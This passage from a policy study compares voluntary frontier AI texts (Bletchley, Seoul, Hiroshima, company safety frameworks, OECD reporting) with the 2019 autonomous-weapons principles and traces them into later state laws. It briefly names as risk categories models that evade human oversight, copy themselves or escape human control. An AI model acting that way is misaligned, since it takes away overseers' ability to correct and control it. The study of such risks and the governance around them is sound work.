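Any text the GGE produces by 2028 may be no more binding than the 2019 principles, so it is useful to compare how other voluntary texts are designed. Between October 2023 and May 2024, governments and companies adopted several on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations are statements by governments, like the guiding principles. The Hiroshima code of conduct and the company commitments made at Seoul list specific actions that private developers should take. Only the two declarations are directly comparable to the guiding principles, because a company can promise to publish a document about its own products far more easily than a hundred governments can agree on weapons they might use against one another.

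### What governments declared at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later.

The signatories mostly "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve". They resolve to identify shared risks, build national policies that could differ by country, and support an international research network. They also declare that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourage them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The only date given is for another meeting, in 2024, and a government could satisfy nearly all of the text by continuing its research programme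 and sending a minister to that summit.

That summit took place in Seoul in May 2024 and produced three government texts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces them in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, the leaders of the G7 countries (a group of large, rich democracies), Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annexed statement on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer ministerial statement. China signed neither the declaration nor the ministerial statement.

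The leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They "note" the company commitments announced the same day. In diplomatic drafting, that word signals less approval than "welcome", which they used for several other documents. The annex lists steps that governments "may" take together, such as sharing information about models and monitoring incidents.

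The ministerial statement is the most specific of the three. Ministers accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight. They planned to work on these thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presents this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The statement goes further than the guiding principles, which contain neither a date nor a planned product, but it expresses only an ambition to develop proposals for consideration.

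The governments at Seoul were this cautious even though no consensus rule bound them. Russia took no part, and a country that disliked the text could decline to join. The Seoul text's verbs are no firmer than those the CCW parties chose in 2019, when they at least used "must" in three paragraphs. Governments seem to write vaguely about a new technology even when they can choose who signs with them, so the veto in Geneva probably explains less of the principles' soft wording than its critics suppose.

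### The two texts for developers

The Hiroshima texts are older than both declarations. The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and that October its leaders welcomed two documents for organisations that develop advanced AI, promising to review and update both (G7 (2023)). One is a code of conduct with eleven actions. The other is a set of guiding principles, which *Hiroshima AI Process*, an inventory by the American policy centre CAIDP, describes as an eleven-point companion to the code. The code explains each action in more detail. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026)) reports that 57 countries and one region have since joined a group of supporters.

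The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to test their systems for risks, watch for misuse after release, publish reports on what the systems can and cannot do, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The code also covers labels for AI-generated content, technical standards, and work on problems such as climate change. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse it.

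Most of the verbs in the code are "should" and "encourage", often softened by "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible". A few passages use "commit to", which is odd in guidance that governments wrote for others to follow. The code has no deadline. It comes closer to a prohibition than anything in the 2019 principles where it states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, although the G7 did not define a substantial risk.

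The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are also the ones that must act on them. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The copy in the AI policy database AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

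The signatory companies promised that they "will" take the steps in eight numbered paragraphs and that each would publish a safety framework on severe risks by the French summit in February 2025. They also affirmed a list of existing good practices that overlaps heavily with the Hiroshima code, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The companies may change their approach later, but they must explain the change publicly. The CCW parties kept the same freedom in 2019 but had no duty to give reasons.

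### The designs compared

| | Guiding principles, 2019 | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul government texts, 2024 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul company commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Mostly unstated; in practice, states and the GGE | Signatory governments; some encouragement to developers | Signatory governments; some encouragement to developers | Developers of advanced AI | The companies that signed |
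| Verbs | "Must" in three paragraphs, mostly "should" elsewhere | "Affirm", "resolve", "encourage" | "Recognise", "support", "plan to" | "Should", "encourage" | "Will", "commit not to" |
| Deadline | None | Next meeting in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds before the French summit, as an ambition | None | Safety framework by the French summit |
| Required publication | None | None | None | Reports on significant new releases ("should") | Safety framework, and reasons for later changes |
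| Reporting | None; voluntary commentaries in 2020 | None | General intention to report progress on safety science | Voluntary yearly report to the OECD, since 2025 | Public account of implementation, with exceptions |
| Outside checking | None | None of the governments themselves | None of the governments themselves | The OECD checks completeness, not truth | Each company decides, and explains its choice |
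| Sanction | None | None | None | Removal from an OECD web page | None |
| Law that already applied | Humanitarian law, including weapons reviews for parties to Additional Protocol I | National law and human rights law | The same, plus treaties on chemical and biological weapons | Privacy, copyright and other national law | National law, with little specific to frontier AI |

The last row matters most for a fair comparison. Principles (a) and (e) mostly restate law that already bound governments, which is partly why the guiding principles could add little. In May 2024, a developer that released a model with dangerous capabilities faced general laws on matters such as privacy and copyright, but very few written for that danger. The European Union's AI Act was not yet in force. The company commitments therefore had a larger gap to fill, and even a modest promise could add something.

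Abbott and Snidal's scale covers legal obligation, precision and delegation. None of the five texts in the table creates any legal obligation. The two texts for developers are clearly more precise than the others. Only the Hiroshima code delegates a task to a third party, and it gives that party very little power.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 had promised in the code to develop monitoring tools. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 gave this job in 2024 to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects data and sets standards on economic policy. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

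The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, each matched to particular actions in the code. The sections on identifying risks, on managing risks and security, and on governance and incidents have eight questions each. The other four cover published information, labels for AI content, research, and benefits to society. Respondents can answer a question about incident reports with a yes or no, but most questions need a written reply, such as a description of the tests used to decide whether a model is fit to leave development.

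An organisation may report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of these conditions, so Zhipu.ai could sign at Seoul but probably can't file a report from China. Organisations that report must answer every question, declare that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and file again within a year. The OECD publishes each report in full. Its staff first check that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true.

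By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 35 of them that year. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, but so had the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. A form that suits all of them cannot require much that is specific to frontier models. Bogen and colleagues found that the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. This flexibility attracted a wide range of participants, but it made the reports hard to compare, and comparison was one of the framework's main purposes.

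In its 2025 report, Anthropic answered the question about testing by referring readers to a section of its website. The rules permit this, and it may spare a company from maintaining two versions of the same description. However, Anthropic can edit its website at any time, so the report doesn't preserve what the company claimed at the time of publication.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* (2026), launched on 28 May 2026, deals with some of these problems. It separates organisations that build models from those that build applications or only use them, and replaces many open questions with boxes to tick. It also adds a question about how an organisation sets thresholds for severe risk, with a footnote that refers to the Seoul commitments. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its other procedures instead. The boxes make answers easier to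 compare, but they also let companies answer with less detail. A company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" after one short exercise or after a year of them, and the two answers look the same unless it adds details.

The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for reporting late, giving inaccurate information or acting out of line with its own report, but not for poor practice that it reports accurately. A developer that admits it has never let an outsider test its models can therefore stay on the list. It could be removed for claiming a test that never happened, but since the OECD doesn't verify answers, a journalist or a former employee would probably have to expose the false claim first.

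Even so, the CCW has nothing as good. When Jānis Kārkliņš invited commentaries on the guiding principles in 2020, governments chose what to write about and did so only once. A yearly form asking every government the same questions, such as who assesses the risks of a new weapon and at what stage, would have shown which procedures changed after 2019 and which already existed. No state would have had to reveal the result of a review.

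### Thresholds for intolerable risk

The central promise in the Seoul company commitments is more demanding than a report. Suppose a company fears that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Paragraphs I to IV commit it to a procedure:

1. Set a threshold, meaning the point at which the risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company should explain how it chose this point and give examples of situations that would cross it.
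2. Assess the model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and monitor how close it comes to the threshold.
3. Explain which safeguards would keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing the model's behaviour so that it refuses certain requests, or guarding its weights against theft.
4. Set out in advance what happens if the model reaches the threshold. The company may continue only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards would stay below that point. If no safeguards can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

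The last commitment is the strictest in any of the texts compared here. It is "deep" as Downs and his colleagues use the term, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a product it had spent heavily on. None of the guiding principles could require a government to give up a weapon that existing law allowed.

But the company also chooses the threshold, and so decides how much it is promising. If it sets the threshold at a level it never expects a model to reach, the promise does not restrict what it does. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have a say in the threshold, though for home governments this again applies only "as appropriate". The company also judges whether its safeguards are adequate. A note at the end of the commitments says it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do so.

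A threshold stated in words, such as "significant help" to an amateur, leaves a company plenty of room to argue that its model has not reached it. In its review of Anthropic's practices, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends replacing qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Numbers would make a breach easier to recognise, but the test behind them could still measure the wrong thing. A model that scores badly on a biology exam, for example, might be useful to someone in a laboratory.

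The frameworks themselves leave companies the same discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies, found that most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who would make the final decision. According to the study, this may be practical while the science is uncertain, but it means outsiders can assess very little before a risk materialises.

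An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the text close to the best possible commitment, short of every company adopting one particular policy. It also expressed regret that the companies had promised nothing about internal deployment, meaning their own staff's use of unreleased models. The criticism is fair, although paragraph I covers the whole life of a model and paragraph IV covers further development, so a company could hardly claim that an unreleased model falls entirely outside its promises. It could more easily claim that it had assessed the model for release and had no separate duty to assess what its engineers do with it.

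### The same duty in three texts

The guiding principles, the Hiroshima code and the company commitments all include risk assessment, so it is useful for comparing their designs. A researcher might want to know, for example, whether anyone properly assessed a new system before its first use.

Under principle (g), risk assessment should run from design to deployment. If the system is an armed drone, a researcher can look for a general procedure in the defence ministry's published manuals. If there isn't one, she can write to the ministry, but the principles don't require it to reply. Principle (g) also doesn't specify which risks the ministry should consider, so even if it published an assessment, she would find it hard to fault it for leaving something out.

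Action 1 of the Hiroshima code is the matching provision. Under it, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The code lists seven kinds of risk to consider, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Developers should use both internal and independent external tests, and document what they do. If a developer has filed a report with the OECD, the researcher can read how the developer says it tests its models, check whether it left out any of the listed risks, and compare the report with the previous year's. She can't tell from this whether the developer ran the tests on the system she cares about. If the developer never filed a report, the code gives her no more information than principle (g) does.

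Paragraph I of the company commitments is worded much like Action 1, with less detail about particular risks, but the paragraphs around it give an outside researcher more to check. She can find out whether a company published a framework by February 2025, whether it contains thresholds, and whether the company explained them. When a model comes out, she can compare the published test results with the framework. If the company reports that a model crossed a threshold and then releases it without the safeguards it had listed, she can show from the company's documents alone that it broke its commitment.

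She still depends on those documents being honest and complete. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit of releasing it, and the company makes that judgement. It should share more with trusted bodies such as its home government, "as appropriate". Defence ministries keep their weapons reviews secret for similar reasons, but the commitments at least require companies to publish the framework itself.

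### Military use

None of the frontier AI texts mentions armed forces. The only weapons they mention are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and they mostly address the danger that a model might help someone outside government make them.

The Seoul government texts come closest to excluding military systems. In several passages, leaders and ministers limited their plans to AI that is "commercially" or "publicly available", which leaves out a model that an army trained for itself on classified data. A commercial model that an army buys is presumably still covered, so the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's Claude would not remove it from the scope of the ministerial statement.

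The company commitments apply to any frontier model, whoever the customer is, but they leave each company to decide which risks are severe. A company could include killing without a human decision among those risks, or never mention it. Anthropic ruled out that use as a term in its dealings with the Pentagon, though the Seoul text did not require it to. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards for military use of its systems, which would go beyond what the company promised in Seoul.

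Governments also accepted language about civilian AI that they resisted for weapons. In the Seoul ministerial statement, the United States, Israel, India, Turkey and others listed explainability and "meaningful human oversight" among the principles of AI safety. In Geneva, American diplomats resisted the phrase "human control" in 2019 and reportedly helped to remove explainability from the 2026 elements. Neither happened under the president who was in office during the Seoul summit. Such terms constrain a government less when they apply to a company's products than when they apply to its own weapons.

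The definitions leave little overlap between the two sets of texts. A small program that lets a drone recognise tanks falls under principle (g), but not under the company commitments, which cover highly capable general-purpose models. Those commitments, and not the CCW, cover a chatbot that could help a terrorist make a virus. A general-purpose model that selects targets for an army would fall under both. The army should assess the weapon under (g) and the developer should assess the model under its own framework, but neither set of texts has a rule on how the two should exchange their findings. The closest is the Hiroshima code, under which developers should share information about risks with public authorities "as appropriate".

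## What have the frontier AI commitments changed, and why does their record differ?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to publish something by a fixed date, so their record is much easier to check than the record of the guiding principles. Twelve of the twenty eventual signatories have published a frontier safety framework, and California, New York and Illinois now have laws about such documents. The guiding principles have no comparable result. But several companies have weakened their most demanding promise, and it is hard to show that any company built or released a model differently because of the commitments.

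### Who published a framework?

The deadline was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the results. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks that March, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, although xAI's was only a draft.

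The number has not grown since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, had the same twelve at the end of 2025. It listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still covered twelve developers in September 2026. Mistral may have a framework that the public can't read, because it signed the European Union's code of practice, under which companies give their frameworks to a regulator.

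The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter standard and got a worse result. It graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Midas Project's tracker and divides the ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. Meta had published a framework but was still among the ten because the Midas Project also judged the content.

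On timing, one of the four tests, the three best-known frameworks do badly, because the Seoul commitments can't have caused documents that came before them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the Seoul commitments as inspired by what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

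The later frameworks do much better. According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, so no more than five of METR's twelve can have had one when the year began. Since METR already counted twelve in March, at least seven companies published theirs within about three months, around the February deadline.

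This cluster is better evidence of an effect than anything in the record of the guiding principles. METR also describes the IBM and Samsung documents as responses to the Seoul commitments, which helps meet the tests on citation and stated reasons. The most plausible alternative cause is the European Union's AI Act, but its duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, so a company preparing for them had no particular reason to publish in February.

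Signing made no visible difference in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, which had never signed.

### What do the frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18. These figures look worse than they are, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The study also graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly.

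In the same assessment, a company that adopted the best practice in each rival's framework would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The typical signatory could therefore improve a great deal by promising only what other companies have already promised.

In their strictest Seoul commitment, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the threshold. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, up from seven in March. Even then, fewer than half of the twenty signatories had written this commitment into a policy.

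The Future of Life Institute reports that four of those eight (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own as they approach a red line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Anthropic did this in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

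The companies can argue that if one of them pauses while the others continue, it may lose a great deal without making anybody safer. But this was equally true in May 2024, when they signed without making a pause conditional on what the others did. The retreat fits the model of Downs and his colleagues, in which an agreement without penalties holds only as long as it requires little. The companies still promise to publish a document, but they have weakened their promise to give up a valuable product.

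### How openly do companies change their promises?

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. To test how well they do this, Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and recorded each material change, such as a higher threshold or a "must" that became a "may". Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of that change.

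Companies made 64 per cent of the changes to their commitments silently, on a strict standard that required them to state what had changed and in which direction. On a lenient standard that required them only to mention the general type of commitment, 30 per cent of the changes were silent. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

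These numbers warrant some caution. A language model did the first round of coding, and no human apart from the author coded the changes independently. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened, which raises the share counted as weakened. The averages also hide large differences between companies. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision of its main policy since version 2.2, so readers can find every edit, while xAI revised its framework four times without any explanation.

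Companies have also been late with reports on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until April, and that first version was short. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

### The White House and Hiroshima commitments

The most careful study of whether AI companies keep their commitments concerns an earlier set. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, covering matters such as red-teaming, watermarks for AI-generated content and the protection of model weights. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the commitments to divide them into 30 indicators. They scored each company one or zero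 on each indicator, based on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83, and Apple lowest, with 13, though Apple had had only five months to comply. The weakest area was the security of model weights, which averaged 17 per cent, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero. Some of those zeros are probably unfair, because a company gains nothing by publishing security details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a firm may keep a commitment without publishing evidence of it. They also point out that several of the companies mostly don't develop models, so the commitment didn't suit them well.

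The study measures compliance but doesn't establish whether the commitments caused it. A company that already tested its models in 2022, before the commitments, would still score a one for red-teaming. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the companies changed anything.

The Hiroshima code has mainly produced reports. Nineteen organisations filed them with the OECD in spring 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the total had reached 60 by November 2026. The OECD reviewed the first reports in September 2025 and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, as summarised in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The review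 relied on the organisations' own descriptions, so its finding is about as strong as one from a review of the 2020 commentaries on the guiding principles would have been.

The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants noticed internal benefits from preparing a report. This is plausible, since a company that has to describe its tests may discover that two departments do them differently. But the evidence may be biased, because Japan's government launched the Hiroshima process and the participants chose to take part.

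The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts graded against their own standards of good practice, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek never signed.

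### What did the government declarations produce?

The clearest product of the Bletchley Declaration is a series of scientific reports, which the nations at Bletchley mandated (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to advise them. The series would probably not exist without the summit, so it does well on the fourth test. It gives governments a common account of the evidence but does not require them to act on it.

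Government AI safety institutes have also spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The declarations deserve less credit for these, because the British and American institutes came from national decisions that the summits publicised and connected. Britain had set up a frontier AI taskforce months before Bletchley and turned it into its institute, and the American government announced its own during the summit week.

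The later summits did little to follow up on the commitments. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes Paris as a shift away from safety and towards AI adoption. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the programme included no follow-up with the companies whose frameworks were due that week. The summit statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) among others, covers science, "solutions" and policy standards but contains no risk thresholds, although ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by then. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. India hosted the next meeting in Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, which suggests how far the emphasis had moved since Bletchley.

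The governments' own declarations therefore have a record similar to that of the guiding principles. They led to more meetings and a useful report, but the governments let their one goal with a deadline lapse without explanation. Only the companies' commitments have a clearly different record.

### From promise to law

Lawmakers have turned parts of those commitments into legal duties. The table compares what companies promised at Seoul with the later rules.

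| Subject | Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Later legal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 | EU code: give it to the AI Office. California: write, publish and comply with one. New York: publish one |
| Thresholds | Define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable | EU code: measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. California: describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds |
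| Changes | Explain them publicly | EU code: send each update to the AI Office. California: publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | No deadline for reports | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours |
| Outside checks | The company decides | Illinois: annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Penalty | None | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million for a first violation |

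The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks from those models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It is stricter than the Seoul text in some places. For example, a company that signs it must have at least one risk tier above its model's current level, so it has to plan for a danger before it arises.

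The Council of the European Union gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the companies announced the Seoul commitments, so the commitments did not give rise to the Act. They more plausibly influenced the code, which experts drafted over the following year, when a dozen frameworks were available as models. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's safety measures with what companies were already doing. A match shows that a measure was familiar, but not necessarily that the drafters took it from a company.

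California offers firmer evidence because its legislature gave a reason for its law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In a passage of the law reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the legislature says that major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report enough, so the state needs mandatory and standardised reports. SB 53 therefore passes the tests on citation and stated reasons, which no weapons law or purchasing rule has done for the guiding principles.

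The passage credits the companies' practice and does not mention Seoul. California's interest also predated the summit. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces the logic of SB 53 to their report: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks. Most likely, a few companies invented the framework in 2023, the Seoul deadline made it common, and California then required it.

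Singer and colleagues say that California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) indicates that New York's bill was already well advanced, so SB 53 can have shaped only its final version. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond anything the companies promised in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

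### Has the law made the promises harder to break?

SB 53 lets companies decide which risks are too high. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The hardest Seoul commitment is therefore binding in California only if a company puts it in its framework and keeps it there.

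Even so, his group thinks OpenAI has broken the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework and promised in it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of human control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. OpenAI assessed both models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, but that policy has no category for loss of control. The company told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident it had complied.

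Anthropic too has a separate document for legal purposes, its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Zhu, its changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody can check the changelog against them. The legal duty may have had the unintended effect of letting companies keep their well-known voluntary policy flexible and make only a second, less prominent document enforceable.

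Zhu's more general lesson is that a list of every changed commitment would be more useful to a regulator than a justification. California requires a company to justify a change to its framework, but the justification can explain a revision's main idea and omit a dozen smaller edits. The "trust but verify" approach that Singer and colleagues defend depends on such details, because an official who can't tell what a company used to promise has little to verify.

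SB 53's narrow scope is another weakness. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considers the narrow scope a mistake. Winshell blames industry lobbying for the loss of stronger safety and liability provisions. However, Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking the state to expand the law's safeguards.

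A public promise can also lead to a lawsuit without a special statute. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The court has not yet ruled on the accusations. A defence ministry would not face a lawsuit like this for exaggerating in Geneva how carefully it assesses its weapons.

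### Why did the records differ?

The number of signatories only partly explains the difference. A small watchdog can read twenty frameworks and name the signatories that failed to write one, which is much harder with 128 governments. But eight of the twenty ignored the deadline or met it only in part despite public scrutiny, including Mistral, whose own government hosted the summit at which the framework was due. Campaigners could also have tracked only the few states that develop the most advanced weapons, but they still would have had no document to look for.

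Asking companies to publish something by a set date seems to have mattered more. At least seven frameworks appeared around the deadline, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks, which the others drew on, without any international deadline. A deadline also has limited influence on what companies write. When Jānis Kārkliņš asked states for commentaries in 2020, the papers he received mostly described what governments were already doing.

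Legislatures could act on frontier AI by majority vote, whereas the CCW needed consensus, and this clearly helped once there was something to enact. But any parliament could also have written the guiding principles into its own law without asking Russia or the United States, and none appears to have done so. The European Union excluded some autonomous weapons from its defence fund, and American senators drafted a rule on human judgement in 2026, but neither based its text on the principles. The principles contained no provision that parliaments could enact and enforce. SB 53 needed something definite to regulate, and the companies had already supplied it by publishing their frameworks.

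A fourth explanation is that the company commitments had a larger gap in the law to fill. If so, paragraph (g) of the principles, on risk assessment, should have had the most influence, because it had much less existing law behind it than (a) or (e). There is little sign that it did. Armed forces adopted risk procedures for their own reasons, and the 2026 negotiators broke (g) up into separate clauses.

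It may matter more whether the practice was new to those who signed. The Seoul commitments called for seventeen companies to adopt a practice that three others already followed, whereas the guiding principles mostly described what professional armed forces already claimed to do. The Seoul text required little change from Anthropic but a fair amount from companies such as Cohere or Amazon, and the effect shows among companies in this second group.

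Military secrecy hides part of the 2019 record, but it can't explain why public tenders and purchasing rules never cite the principles. AI companies keep secrets too. Most disclosed nothing about how they protect their model weights, but researchers could still establish which promises they had kept in other areas.

No published study appears to compare the guiding principles with the frontier AI commitments. The closest studies cover only companies and disagree about what voluntary commitments are good for. Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the design of the White House text, which was vague, addressed very different companies in the same words and had no means of verification. All of that applies to the guiding principles too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more doubtful that safety frameworks can hold a company to account, and suggests that they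 currently work better as internal tools. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect mandatory disclosure to produce evidence for better rules later.

The design of the 2019 principles explains well why so few outsiders can tell what they changed. Design explains less about the pause pledges, which were among the clearest promises any company made. Companies weakened those pledges because keeping them had become burdensome, and more precise wording would only have made the change easier to see.

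### A comparison with the 2015 cyber norms

The United Nations' 2015 cyber norms are a useful outside comparison because they closely resemble the guiding principles. Experts from twenty states agreed on them by consensus, also in eleven paragraphs lettered (a) to (k), and the General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by them. They are voluntary, have no deadline, and concern an activity that governments keep secret and that international law already covered. If secrecy, consensus, earlier law and many addressees are enough to make a text ineffective, the cyber norms should have done as badly as the principles.

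The 2015 UN cyber norms have arguably failed to change how states behave. Norm (f) asks states not to damage critical infrastructure in breach of their international obligations. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their work, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, although a Russian expert had joined the consensus on the norms.

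Governments do, however, use the cyber norms to criticise one another. In May 2022 the European Union blamed Russia for an attack on a satellite network an hour before the invasion of Ukraine. It said such behaviour was contrary to the expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set for themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such criticism as evidence that a norm exists, even when a state breaks it. Governments have also kept working on the text. In 2021 another group of experts wrote guidance on what each of the eleven norms requires.

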